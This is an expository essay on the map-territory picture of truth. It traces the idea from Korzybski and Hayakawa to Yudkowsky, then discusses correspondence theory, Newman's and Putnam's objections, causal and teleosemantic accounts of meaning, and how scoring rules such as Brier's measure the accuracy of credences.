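# The map-territory picture of truth and its philosophical rivals

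## The picture and its history

In the map-territory picture, a belief is like a map, the world is the territory, and a belief is true when the two match. The phrase "the map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War and wrote about language and science as an independent scholar. Eighty years after Korzybski coined the phrase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, built an account of truth around it, and some AI researchers now use the same vocabulary. The picture is related to an older and broader view, the correspondence theory of truth, which philosophers have argued over for most of the last century.

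A map, in this sense, is anything in an agent that represents the world, whether a single belief, a set of beliefs or a model. The territory is the world, including the agent that holds the map, since a brain or a computer is also part of the world.

### Sally's marble

*The Useful Idea of Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2012) starts with the Sally-Anne false-belief task, a test for small children that Yudkowsky credits to a 1985 paper by the psychologists Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a covered basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a lidded box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. Children under about four say the box, where the marble is, while older children say the basket. Yudkowsky concludes that the younger children model only where the marble is, while the older ones also model where Sally thinks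 it is and so can notice when her belief differs from reality.

A belief is a state of an agent that represents the world as being a certain way. Its truth condition is the way the world must be for the belief to be true. The truth condition of Sally's belief is that the marble is in the basket. That condition held when she left the room but no longer held when she came back, although nothing in her head had changed. If Fred also believes that the marble is in the basket, his brain and hers are in different physical states with the same truth condition. People usually express what the two states have in common as a sentence or proposition. The word "belief" can mean either the state or the thing believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, this ambiguity helped discourage philosophers from treating beliefs as the basic bearers of truth.

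The logician Alfred Tarski gave truth conditions a standard form, called the T-schema. For example, the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Replacing "snow is white" with "grass is green" on both sides gives the truth condition of that sentence, and the same goes for the rest of the language. The left side mentions a sentence and the right side is about snow, although the schema looks trivial because both sides are in English. The difference is easier to see in Sally's case, where one side is a pattern of firing neurons and the other is a small plastic ball.

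The schema cannot supply a truth condition where none exists. Yudkowsky imagines a literature professor who teaches that a novelist called Elaine is a "post-utopian", as shown by her "colonial alienation". The students learn only to answer one phrase with the other. The schema still yields a line for "Elaine is a post-utopian", but someone who has no idea what Elaine would have to be like cannot learn it from that line. A claim can, however, have a truth condition that nobody can check. Suppose someone fires a photon into the void between galaxies. Past a certain distance, the expansion of the universe puts it permanently out of reach, and no later observation can provide evidence about whether it still exists. Yudkowsky holds that "it still exists" is true anyway.

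Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are given as probabilities between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.75 in rain goes with a credence of 0.25 in no rain. In *Skill: The Map is Not the Territory*, posted four days after the first essay, Yudkowsky says that beliefs can be probabilistic but reality is one way or the other, which puts credences entirely in the map. That seems right for rain, but it makes "matching" harder to understand, because there is nothing in the weather for the 0.75 to match.

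### Why two words

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that anyone who judges Sally's belief to be false is comparing their own belief about Sally with their own belief about the marble, and both of those are maps. Nobody can compare a belief directly with the world, so perhaps "true" is just what people call the beliefs they share, and a way of claiming authority over those who don't share them.

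Yudkowsky grants that calling one's own belief true means comparing a map of one's map with one's map of the territory, which is why "I believe the sky is blue, and that's true" tells a listener hardly more than "the sky is blue". He answers that people still get surprised. Beliefs determine what a person predicts, but "only reality gets to determine my experimental results". Someone who firmly believes that he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but his belief won't stop the fall. Because predictions and results sometimes differ, Yudkowsky needs two names, "belief" for whatever produces the predictions and "reality" for whatever produces the results.

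The comparison takes place inside a head, but one side of it comes from outside. Yudkowsky gives the example of an untied shoelace. Light from the lace enters the eye and changes the shape of a molecule in a receptor cell. This sets off nerve impulses that reach the visual cortex and then the regions that recognise objects, and the brain drops its earlier belief that the lace was tied.

This is a good argument for two words. It is less clearly an argument for a third, "truth", and Yudkowsky takes up that gap himself. He imagines an AI that works alone and never has to argue with anyone. It stores a 98 percent probability that the sky outside is clear and blue. Someone ships the computer to another continent, the sensors pick up the black of night, and the AI works out that it was wrong about the hour and rewrites its memory. It has managed all of this without the word "true". What it would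 lack, he argues, is a way to state rules about maps in general: that an accurate map of a city, whatever the city, makes a traveller more likely to reach the airport on time, or that nobody draws an accurate map with eyes closed. An agent needs such rules if it wants to improve the way it forms beliefs. (Deflationists agree that the word earns its keep in generalisations, and draw a very different moral.)

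### Korzybski's map

The slogan began in a different field. Korzybski (1931) presented *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics* to the American Mathematical Society in New Orleans on 28 December. *Korzybski: A Biography* (Kodish, 2015) reports that he had hoped to give two or three talks but missed the deadlines for the psychology and medical sections, then spent three weeks on a paper he had expected to write in a few days. He reprinted the paper as a supplement to his main book, *Science and Sanity* (1933).

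Korzybski was addressing a dispute among mathematicians about infinity and the foundations of mathematics. He thought most of those who cared about it blamed the law that a thing either is B or is not B. He told them that giving up one such law while keeping the rest of their Aristotelian habits of language and psychology would not end the chaos. His cure was a new discipline of language, which he called General Semantics, and he used maps to explain it.

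Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. If a map shows them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw, a traveller who relies on it will waste effort and, in an emergency, may come to harm. Korzybski said that one could call such a map "not true" or say that its structure is not similar to that of the territory. He then set out four propositions about maps and gave each a counterpart about language. The table puts them next to the rules that S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor who popularised Korzybski's system, published a few years later.

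| Korzybski on maps, 1931 | Korzybski on language, 1931 | Hayakawa's rules, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| A map's structure may or may not be similar to the territory's | Languages have structure | (no counterpart) |
| Similar structures share "logical" characteristics: if a correct map has Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, so has the territory | Speakers whose language differs in structure from the world make predictions that fail | (no counterpart) |
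| A map is not the territory | Words are not the things they represent | A map is not the territory; words are not things |
| An ideal map would contain a map of the map, and so on without end | People use language to speak about language | People can make maps of maps indefinitely, with or without any relation to a territory |
| (no counterpart) | (no counterpart) | A map does not represent all of a territory |

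Korzybski put the main idea into one sentence of the 1933 book: a map is not the territory, but a correct one has a "similar structure to the territory", which is why it is useful. Only the first half, a warning against confusing the map with the territory, became famous. The second half explains why maps work. For example, a map of cities is useful because the relations between the dots on the paper follow the relations between the cities.

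The mathematician Eric Temple Bell used nearly the same image that year and gave the idea its technical name, isomorphism. If each man in a group is paired with a number so that one man is older than another exactly when his number is greater, anyone can study who is older than whom from the numbers alone, even though the men are not numbers. Bell's version makes clear what Korzybski's leaves vague, that "similar structure" means rather little until someone says which relations the map has to preserve. A map printed in mirror image still has Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, but a traveller who follows it will go the wrong way.

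### What Hayakawa dropped, and what Edney objects to

The historian of cartography Matthew Edney (2026), in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, went back to these texts and found that the metaphor had changed as it was passed on. He writes that Hayakawa's 1939 restatement left out the founding premise, that a map is correct because its structure is similar to the territory's. The premise is plainly missing from Hayakawa's summary list of rules. But Hayakawa (1940) kept it elsewhere in *Language in action*, at least in that edition. An early chapter warns that even a beautiful map is useless to a traveller unless it accurately shows how places are related, "the structure of the territory". The omission still mattered because the list was what people copied, and Edney finds later commentators quoting Hayakawa's rules as Korzybski's own.

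Edney's larger complaint is that the metaphor was never coherent. Korzybski uses "map" sometimes for a whole language and sometimes for a particular piece of writing. His first three propositions describe maps that people use, but the fourth describes an impossible one, which he borrowed from the philosopher Josiah Royce's thought experiment about a perfect map of England drawn on English ground. Edney suspects that Korzybski included it only because he needed a parallel for his point about language describing language. The metaphor rests on what Edney calls a naive idea of maps, held by the public rather than by map scholars, in which every map is a store of measured fact that could in principle become a perfect image.

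Only some of this criticism carries over to beliefs. The slide between languages and texts mostly does not, since a belief is a particular representation and is unlikely to be mistaken for a language. The fourth proposition suits beliefs better than it suits paper maps. A map that contains itself is unusual, but people often have beliefs about beliefs, as the older child in the Sally-Anne task does. The charge of naivety is harder to answer. Bell had already remarked that one stretch of country can have a road map, a geological map and a sociological map, each useless for the purposes of the others. If real maps are selective in that way, then "the belief matches the world" leaves out which aspects of the world the belief has to match, and picturing a good road atlas does not supply them.

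### From slogan to theory of truth

Yudkowsky came across the phrase as a young reader of A. E. van Vogt's Null-A science-fiction novels, whose hero has it as his motto. Van Vogt serialised the first of them in 1945. Yudkowsky credits Korzybski with inventing the phrase. By his own account, he tried Korzybski's *Science and Sanity* as a boy, gave up very quickly, and learned Korzybski's ideas from the later version of Hayakawa's book.

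Yudkowsky's version of the picture shows Hayakawa's influence. Hayakawa had already used "map" for a person's beliefs, describing a child who grows up "with a false map in his head" and keeps running into trouble. He had also tied maps to prediction, writing that scientists regard a map as true when things turn out as it led them to expect, and then only for the time being. Yudkowsky keeps a looser version of this link. He holds that true beliefs are more likely to yield correct predictions, so predictive success is evidence of truth but not part of its definition.

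The use of Tarski seems to be Yudkowsky's own addition. Korzybski met Tarski at a congress where Tarski read two papers, but Kodish reports that Korzybski valued the Polish logicians' work for its logic with three or more truth values, which he considered an important advance beyond Aristotle. Korzybski wanted to get away from two-valued thinking, whereas Yudkowsky keeps two values for the territory and allows intermediate degrees only in the map.

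Structural similarity has almost vanished from Yudkowsky's version. In the 2012 essays, a belief is true when reality falls inside its truth condition, and he does not say that the belief must resemble anything. Korzybski had a theory of what makes a map good, but only a passing interest in the word "true". Yudkowsky is explaining truth itself, though in these essays he says little about what the match between belief and reality consists of. He says more in an older parable about a shepherd who counts sheep with pebbles.

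### The correspondence theory and its rivals

Yudkowsky rightly allows that his account may be conventional in philosophy. It is a form of the correspondence theory, the view that truth consists in a relation between a belief or sentence and reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory to Plato and Aristotle and distinguishes two medieval lines of descent. In one, truth is a kind of likeness or conformity between thought and thing, as Thomas Aquinas held. In the other, a sentence is true simply if things are as it signifies. Korzybski belongs in the first line because he held that a correct map has a structure similar to the territory's. Yudkowsky talks of maps throughout, but his truth conditions put him nearer the second.

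Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave the correspondence theory its best-known modern form early in the twentieth century, as part of their case for realism against the idealists of the day. In most earlier versions, a judgment is true when its predicate fits the object its subject names, as "Theaetetus sits" is true when Theaetetus is sitting. This account fails for a judgment such as "if whales are fish, then some fish are mammals", which does not apply one predicate to one subject. Russell's 1912 formula avoids the problem by saying that a belief is true when some fact corresponds to it and false when none does. Yudkowsky speaks of "reality" without dividing it into facts. He therefore doesn't have to say what a fact is, but he can say less about what a true belief corresponds to.

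The theory has three main rivals. Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true when it belongs to a suitably coherent system of beliefs. Pragmatists explain truth by success in action, or by what inquiry would eventually settle on. Deflationists hold that the T-schema is a complete account of truth, and that truth has no deeper nature for a theory of matching to explain. In recent decades, deflationists have largely replaced the other two groups as the main opposition.

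## What makes a belief match the world

Anyone who says that a true belief matches the world still has to explain the matching. In *Reference*, David Chapman, a former AI researcher who writes about the limits of formal rationality, accepts that the belief "Samantha is white" is true because Samantha, a dog, is white. But he objects that this only describes what a theory of belief would have to explain. It leaves open what sort of thing in a head could be about a dog, how that thing connects physically to the dog, and why it is about this Samantha when many dogs have that name. Philosophers have tried to explain the connection through the structure a belief shares with its object, the causes that produce the belief, and the belief's function.

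### Shared structure

The simplest idea is that a belief matches the world by resembling what it is about. But beliefs don't look like anything, and critics of the correspondence theory like to echo George Berkeley's remark that an idea can be like nothing but an idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in response that the likeness can be abstract. The truth that the cat is on the mat doesn't meow or smell, but its parts may fit together the same way the fact's parts do. Computers also give a reason to drop visible likeness. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) looked for a physical test of whether a machine has gained knowledge. He rejected the idea that the machine's map should look increasingly like its surroundings, because a computer can store an excellent map as zeros and ones.

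Mathematicians make the abstract likeness exact with the notion of a structure-preserving map, which is what Bell meant by isomorphism. Take a relation R among the items on the map and a relation S among the things in the territory, and let f(a) be the thing that item a stands for. The map preserves structure when, for every pair of items a and b,

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

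Korzybski's wrong map shows Dresden, Paris and Warsaw as dots in that order from left to right. Here R is "left of", S is "west of", and each dot stands for the city it is labeled with. The map correctly places Warsaw to the right of the other two, but it wrongly places Dresden to the left of Paris, since Dresden is not west of Paris.

Beliefs have parts too, roughly concepts, and on this account a belief is true when its parts stand for things that are related in the corresponding way. This works for "the marble is in the basket" but much less well for "the marble is in the basket or the box", because nobody has found a thing in the world that "or" stands for. Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein avoided this problem by requiring only the simplest truths to match facts. A sentence of the form "p or q" is then true when p is true or q is true, and "not p" is true when p is false, so the logical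 words don't need to stand for anything.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin rejected the whole approach because he thought it projects features of language onto the world. He thought convention ties a statement as a whole to a situation. But people understand countless new sentences and can't have learned a separate convention for each, so the parts of a sentence must contribute something.

### Newman's objection

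The mathematician Max Newman, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), found a deeper problem with Russell's claim that people know only the structure of the outside causes of their perceptions. Newman took this to mean that some relation with that structure holds among those causes.

Newman's reply rests on a theorem, which *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes. The members of any collection A stand in relations "having any assigned structure compatible with the cardinal number of A", where the cardinal number is how many members there are. The proof uses the mathematical definition of a relation as a set of ordered pairs. Given any map, we can pair its items one to one with any members of the collection, provided there are enough of them. We can then define a new relation that holds between two members exactly when the map's relation holds between their partners, so the map preserves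 structure by construction. A person who knows only that the world contains some relations with a given structure therefore knows only that it contains enough things, and the only question left for observation is how many there are.

Anyone can make the map of the three cities correct in this way without redrawing it. One way is to define a relation called "schwest of" that holds from Dresden to Paris, from Dresden to Warsaw and from Paris to Warsaw, and between no other pairs. The left-to-right order of the dots preserves this relation. Another is to keep "west of" and change the key, so that the dot marked Dresden stands for Paris and the dot marked Paris stands for Dresden.

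Newman expected the objection that "schwest of" is not a real relation because somebody made it up. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* recounts that he thought this defence would have to give up distinguishing real relations from fictitious ones and distinguish important relations from trivial ones instead, which is much harder to defend. The paper proposes using order in time, so that a relation somebody constructs from an earlier theory ranks below the relations that were there first. "Schwest of" fails this test because whoever defined it had to derive it from the map.

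The cities show why the test is not enough. The wrong map places Dresden, Paris and Warsaw from left to right, which is their alphabetical order, and nobody invented alphabetical order to make a bad map count as correct. The map is bad only because travellers read left and right on a map as west and east.

Some philosophers think Newman's objection does less damage than this. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* points out that Russell already held that people perceive some relations, so he never had to let just any relation count. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. If a theory says only that some relations have the right pattern, it is as empty as Newman thought. If it singles out the structure of the relations between objects, while leaving open which objects they are, it tells people a great deal.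 Both replies seem right, but they help with a map only after something has settled which relation the map is about, and structure alone can't settle that.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, took the problem further around 1980. Suppose every sentence in a language already has its correct truth value, and each object in the world is assigned its own partner. Paris's partner might be Sally's marble, and Dresden's might be the planet Saturn. We then reinterpret every name to refer to the partner of its old object, and every predicate to apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. "Paris" now refers to the marble and "Dresden" to Saturn, while "is west of" refers to a relation that the marble bears to Saturn because Paris is west of Dresden. "Paris is west of Dresden" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before. Someone could therefore know the truth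 value of every sentence and still not know what any of the words refer to.

The usual reply is that "Paris" refers to Paris because people's use of the name goes back to dealings with that city, and nobody's use of it goes back to a marble. Putnam answered that "goes back to" is only more language, which can be reinterpreted in the same way. This looks like a mistake. On the usual reply, the causes themselves fix what "Paris" refers to, rather than a sentence about them, and reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change the causes. David Lewis added that some relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit their use. This rules out the relation between the marble and Saturn, but it is less obvious how it applies to the alphabet.

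### Pebbles and sheep

Yudkowsky's answer is also causal. *The Simple Truth*, published on the site Read the Sequences, describes a shepherd who lives before formal mathematics and can't tell in the evening whether all his sheep are back. When he stops looking early, he finds a dead sheep about one morning in ten. So he nails a bucket beside the gate, drops in a pebble as each sheep goes out, removes one as each comes home, and goes to bed when the bucket is empty.

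Chapman retells the story in his online book *Meaningness* and adds a proof that the method works. Let s be the number of sheep outside and p the number of pebbles in the bucket. At dawn both are 0. Both rise by one when a sheep goes out and fall by one when a sheep comes in. Since p and s start equal and always change by the same amount, they stay equal all day, so when p is 0, no sheep are outside.

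In Yudkowsky's version, a visiting official named Mark can't see how pebbles in a bucket could track sheep, because sheep never touch buckets. The shepherd shows him a flap of cloth on the gate. A passing sheep pushes the cloth aside, which releases a pebble into the bucket. The shepherd explains that beliefs about shoelaces work the same way, because light and nerve cells link the lace to the belief, which is itself a pattern in nerve cells. Mark keeps asking when the pebble becomes magic, though no step in the process involves magic.

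Mark also hopes to get more sheep by adding pebbles. The shepherd has tried something similar with dollar bills. He hid them under a blanket, set aside one paperclip for each, and then added an extra paperclip. When he took the bills out, he had one paperclip too many and no extra dollar. He says the match "comes from reality controlling my beliefs, not the other way around".

This deals with much of Newman's problem. Thirty-seven pebbles are equal in number to countless other collections, but these pebbles are in the bucket because sheep went through the gate. Chapman contrasts the shepherd with a woman who walks past on her way to a fair, carrying a bucket of 37 pebbles while 37 sheep happen to be out. Her pebbles don't represent his sheep, even if they are physically identical to his pebbles. Chapman concludes that nothing inside a bucket or a head makes it represent anything. The shepherd's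 bucket represents his sheep because of the whole history of dealings between shepherd, gate, pebbles and sheep.

A causal theorist can accept most of that, since the woman's pebbles have no causal connection with the sheep. Chapman's point that someone has to maintain the connection, and that this takes judgement, is more awkward for the theorist. A crumbly pebble may break in two when it lands in the bucket, or a ewe may go out pregnant and come back with a lamb. If the shepherd removes a pebble for each animal that passes him, including the lamb, the bucket will be empty with one sheep still on the hill. The proof above is correct, but it assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as one sheep and one pebble.

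Chapman also warns against building a general theory on the bucket, because pebbles and sheep are in constant contact and people often think about things they have no contact with. Yudkowsky's photon that no observation can reach is an example. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought that representation properly begins where contact lapses. *The middle distance*, on the blog Drossbucket, collects his examples. The best known is an imaginary "super-sunflower". In the popular story, ordinary sunflowers follow the Sun and droop when it goes behind a redwood. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree a minute while the Sun is hidden, so it faces roughly the right way when the Sun comes out.

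Another of Smith's examples shows that contact can be too close. A computer stores 32 binary digits along with a check code that records how many of them are ones. If a cosmic ray flips a digit but leaves the code unchanged, the two no longer agree and the computer can detect the fault. A code that changed whenever the data did would be perfectly correlated with the data, so the computer could not use it to detect faults.

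### Caused but wrong

False beliefs have causes too, so being caused by the world is not enough to make a belief match it. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who held that the Sun goes round the Earth. His beliefs about the Sun's motion came from watching the Sun and were as firmly connected to it as Copernicus's were, but they were false. The post argues that a representation can be good or bad but a causal relation can't, because one thing either causes another or it doesn't.

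The bucket has the same problem. Early on, the shepherd sometimes tossed in extra pebbles for fun and then spent hours looking for sheep that were already home. Everyone would say that the bucket was wrong on those evenings. But if the pebbles represent whatever causes them to be there, they correctly represented the number of sheep outside plus the number of extra pebbles. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", and a simple causal theory then implies that the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night" and is true.

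Measuring the connection more carefully doesn't help. The standard measure is mutual information, which says how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when someone learns the state of another. If H stands for uncertainty, or entropy, the mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Flint considered defining the growth of knowledge as a rise in mutual information between an object and its surroundings, but rejected the definition because ordinary rocks would meet it. Light that bounces off people and buildings also hits rocks and disturbs their electrons. At that scale, a rock has a great deal of mutual information with human affairs, yet nobody thinks it has learned anything. Flint wanted to be able to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner had built a model of human psychology, and he couldn't do that with a definition that every rock meets.

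Lorenzo, a reader of Flint's series, suggested measuring the knowledge in an object by counting the yes-or-no questions an observer could answer with access to it and limited effort. By this measure, a chemistry textbook contains far more knowledge than a rock, even if a very patient chemist could work out the textbook from the rock. Flint liked the suggestion, but it assumes an observer who can already understand things, which is the ability that needed explaining.

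### What a belief is for

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan looked for the missing standard in biology. A heart that stops is a bad heart because it is still supposed to pump blood. It has that function because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and breed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories of this kind, also called teleosemantics, say that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and they generally take a thing's function to be whatever selection favoured it for doing.

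In Millikan's simple example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the others dive. Diving protects them only when there is danger at that place and time, and on the occasions when there was, the habit helped their ancestors survive. So a slap means that there is danger here and now. A beaver that slaps its tail at a floating branch has raised a false alarm. This is hard to count as an error on a causal theory, because branches are among the things that cause slaps. Most slaps could even be false alarms, since selection can preserve a signal that is usually wrong if a needless dive does little harm and a missed warning may be fatal.

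This approach also gives structure a useful role. Mann and Pain distinguish natural covariation, like that between the rock and the people nearby, from a mapping defined by a function. They argue that critics who deny teleosemantics can give states a truth value have overlooked the second. The beavers have such a mapping, in which the place and time of the slap correspond to the place and time of the danger. This mapping preserves structure in the sense defined above, and Newman's freedom to choose another relation is gone, because only this one explains why diving keeps beavers alive. The same reasoning rules out the alphabetical reading of the map of cities, because mapmakers arrange the dots from left to right to show travellers what lies to the east, not to show alphabetical order.

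Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, came to a similar view from the map-territory picture. *Teleosemantics!* (Demski, 2023) describes how the picture had left him confused about how a symbol gets its meaning. A paper map means something to a person who reads it. But if beliefs are maps, it seems that somebody inside the head has to read them, and that reader needs beliefs too. Demski's answer is that a symbol means whatever something has optimized it to reflect accurately. This also explains why the map is about the territory and not the reverse, since people make the two match by adjusting the map. Mutual information can't explain this because it is symmetrical, so the territory carries as much information about the map as the map does about the territory.

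The alternative Demski had in mind was that a belief means whatever gives the best overall fit, as if someone slid a transparent map over the country until it lined up. He objects that many good fits are accidents. He also imagines a blindfolded man who thinks he is in London when he is in Paris. The man's detailed picture of the streets around him may be entirely wrong, but it is still a picture of London. A defender could say that years of accurate beliefs tie the picture to London, but Demski doubts that the accurate beliefs must always outweigh the mistaken ones, and he dislikes making the meaning of one part of a map depend on every other part.

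"Optimized" covers not only natural selection but also a person revising a theory to fit new data, or a training procedure adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. This broader sense helps explain new beliefs, which are hard for a purely biological account to explain because natural selection didn't act on them. Ptolemy's ancestors, for example, didn't have more children because of a theory of the Sun's orbit. Millikan answers that selection shaped general abilities to learn, and that particular beliefs derive their functions from those abilities. Demski can say more directly that Ptolemy's theory was about the Sun's motion because Ptolemy adjusted it to fit that motion, and that it was false because it didn't fit.

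That is a good answer to the Ptolemy objection, but it depends on how we describe what Ptolemy was doing. All his data concerned where the Sun appears in the sky, and his theory predicted that fairly well. If he optimized it to reflect the Sun's apparent position, it was roughly true. Philosophers usually discuss this difficulty using frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. In a pond, these are nearly always flies and nearly always food, so it is hard to tell from the frog's evolutionary history whether its visual state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Millikan would ask what the frog's digestion needs and answer "food". No such bodily need settles what a belief about the solar system represents.

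Lies are also a problem for the idea that a sentence gets its meaning from being optimized to fit the world. Someone who says "the sun is green today" to deceive has not optimized the sentence to fit anything, yet it still means that the sun is green. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski replies that a community maintains the meanings of its words by correcting people who misuse them. One speaker may use "wire" to mean a hose, but everyone else's corrections preserve the usual meaning. This seems right for public language, but private beliefs have no community to correct them, so their meaning must come from the brain's own efforts to get things right.

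The most famous objection is Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms by chance from particles in a swamp. He seems to think about lunch. But he has no history, so if meaning depends on past selection, he has no thoughts about anything when he first appears, even though his brain is exactly like that of someone who has thoughts.

Demski sees two options. On a historical reading, a state has meaning only if something actually optimized it. Swampman's first thoughts then have no meaning, though Demski adds that they may soon gain it as his brain starts correcting them against what he sees. On a structural reading, the state only needs to be well explained as if something had optimized it, as a grandmaster's moves are well explained by the aim of winning. Swampman then has thoughts from the start. But somewhere in the universe, drifting atoms of gas must at some moment spell out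 "1+1=2", and on this reading they form a true statement. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that the structural reading is no longer teleosemantics. He would instead ask whether the system contains parts that produce the state and parts that use it, which would give thoughts to Swampman but not to the gas.

Demski regards the choice as open and says his discussion is too loose for firm conclusions. He also cites the philosopher David Papineau, who compares teleosemantics to the claim that water is H2O. Imagining another liquid that behaves just like water doesn't refute that claim, and Papineau thinks imagining Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics either. This reply is fair if teleosemantics is a discovery about how representation works in animals, but it helps less if the theory is supposed to explain what "about" means.

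All these proposals explain how a belief gets its truth condition. If Millikan is right that a beaver's tail slap means danger here and now, then the slap is true as long as there is danger here and now, and no further matching is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes more generally that the correspondence relation is neither more nor less mysterious than meaning.

### Truths without a territory

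The examples so far, sheep, cities and the Sun, are all physical things. Seventeen is prime, and most people believe that cruelty is wrong, but it is hard to point to the part of the world that either belief maps.

Causal accounts of how beliefs match the world fail for mathematics, since the number 17 does not reflect light or touch anything. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf turned this into a dilemma in 1973. If mathematical sentences are true in the same way as sentences about cities, they seem to describe objects that have no effects, and it is a puzzle how anyone could know about them. If they are true in some other way, that way needs to be explained. Mutual information has the same problem. A quantity that can take only one value has zero entropy, so it shares zero information with everything. Seventeen is necessarily prime, so by this measure neither a brain nor a textbook contains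 any information about whether it is prime. A commenter on Flint's series considered what it would mean for a rock to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers then still unproved, is true. The commenter's best guess was that someone would have to carve a proof on the rock, but the commenter admitted to having almost no idea.

Shared structure works much better as an account of mathematical beliefs. It makes no difference to arithmetic whether three things are sheep or pebbles, and some philosophers hold that mathematics is only about structure. If they are right, Newman's objection that structure leaves the objects unknown does not apply to mathematics. But they have trouble accounting for infinite structures, since the physical world may not contain enough things to form one.

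An older approach denies that such truths need a territory. Hume defined truth as agreement either with the relations between ideas or with matters of fact. The Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) describes a modern version of this distinction, in which people create some truths by definition, such as that bachelors are unmarried men, and find others, such as that there is a chair in the room. Mathematics doesn't fit easily into the first group. People chose what "prime" means, but they didn't choose that 17 is prime and 91 is not, and many people guess wrong about 91. Yudkowsky argued that everyone needs a word for reality because their predictions sometimes fail, and by that test mathematics has some kind of territory too.

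For ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia lists four replies that a correspondence theorist might give, and they have counterparts in mathematics.

| Reply | "Cruelty is wrong" | "Seventeen is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivism | Neither true nor false, but a command or an expression of feeling | Neither true nor false, but a move in a game with symbols |
| Error theory | False, because there are no moral facts | False, because there are no numbers |
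| Reductionism | True because of facts about social behaviour | True because of facts about linguistic conventions |
| Standing firm | True because of a moral fact | True because of a fact about numbers |

Noncognitivism goes well with Demski's point about direction. People adjust their beliefs to fit the world, but they give commands to change the world, and moral claims often seem closer to commands. However, noncognitivism has trouble explaining how people reason with moral claims. For example, someone might argue that cruelty is wrong and leaving the dog out in the snow is cruel, so leaving the dog out is wrong. This argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. It is hard to see how this could be so if the first premise can't be true or false, and many philosophers think arguments like this one refute noncognitivism.

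Pluralists about truth try to keep the attractions of each reply. They hold that truth is correspondence for claims about dogs and snow, and that something else plays the same role for claims about right and wrong. They then have to say what property the argument about the dog preserves from premises to conclusion, if its premises are true in different ways. Their usual answer is a general property of being true, and correspondence is only one way of having it. A correspondence theorist who accepts this answer gives up the claim that truth is always a match with the world.

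## Accuracy when beliefs come in degrees

A credence of 0.7 in rain is neither true nor false, whether or not it rains. Rationalists think nearly all beliefs come in degrees, so they need another way to describe how well a map matches the territory. They usually still treat propositions as true or false, and ask how close a person's credences come to the ideal of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

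### Uncertainty belongs to the map

In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), the physicist Jaynes gave the name "mind projection fallacy" to the mistake of treating something in one's own mind as a property of nature. He described two forms of it. In the first, people mistake what they imagine for something real. The Alignment Forum's entry *Mind projection fallacy* gives the example of sweetness, which people attribute to sugar although sugar has only chemical properties that the brain interprets as sweet. In the second, people who don't know what will happen conclude that nature hasn't settled it.

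Jaynes illustrated the point with two draws from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without showing them. An onlooker's credence that the first ball is red should be 0.5. If she then sees that the second ball is red, her credence should drop to 0. The second draw can't have affected the first, so only her information has changed. Jaynes added that a programmer could write a hundred different deterministic programs whose output has the same long-run frequencies as a "random" process. He concluded that no statistical test can detect randomness in the world.

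He made the same complaint about quantum mechanics, arguing that physicists who say some events have no cause have shown only that nobody has found one. His argument is a good reason not to infer indeterminism from ignorance, but it doesn't show that hidden causes exist. If some events do have objective chances, those chances are part of the territory and a credence can match them. David Lewis held that someone who knows that the chance of rain is 76 percent should have a credence of 0.76. Even then, the chance and the credence are different things, since someone who hasn't heard the forecast still has some credence in rain. Yudkowsky follows Jaynes in *Probability is in the Mind* and so puts credences entirely in the map.

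### Scoring a credence

The best-known measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier worried that forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit how their employers rated them. If the rating counted exact hits, a forecaster did best to report the most probable temperature, but if it averaged the size of the errors, the median was a better choice. Brier wanted a rating that nobody could improve by reporting something other than their real opinion.

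His score is a penalty, so lower is better. For a credence x in a proposition, the penalty is

(1 − x)² if the proposition is true, and x² if it is false.

Under Brier's rule, a credence of 0.7 in rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Penalties for several propositions are added together. The logarithmic penalty is −ln of the credence given to what happened, which is about 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most when someone is certain of something false. Being certain of rain on a dry day gets a penalty of 1 under Brier's rule and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic one.

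A score is proper if people expect the lowest penalty when they report the credence they really have, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. To check this for Brier's rule, suppose someone's credence is p and she reports x. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

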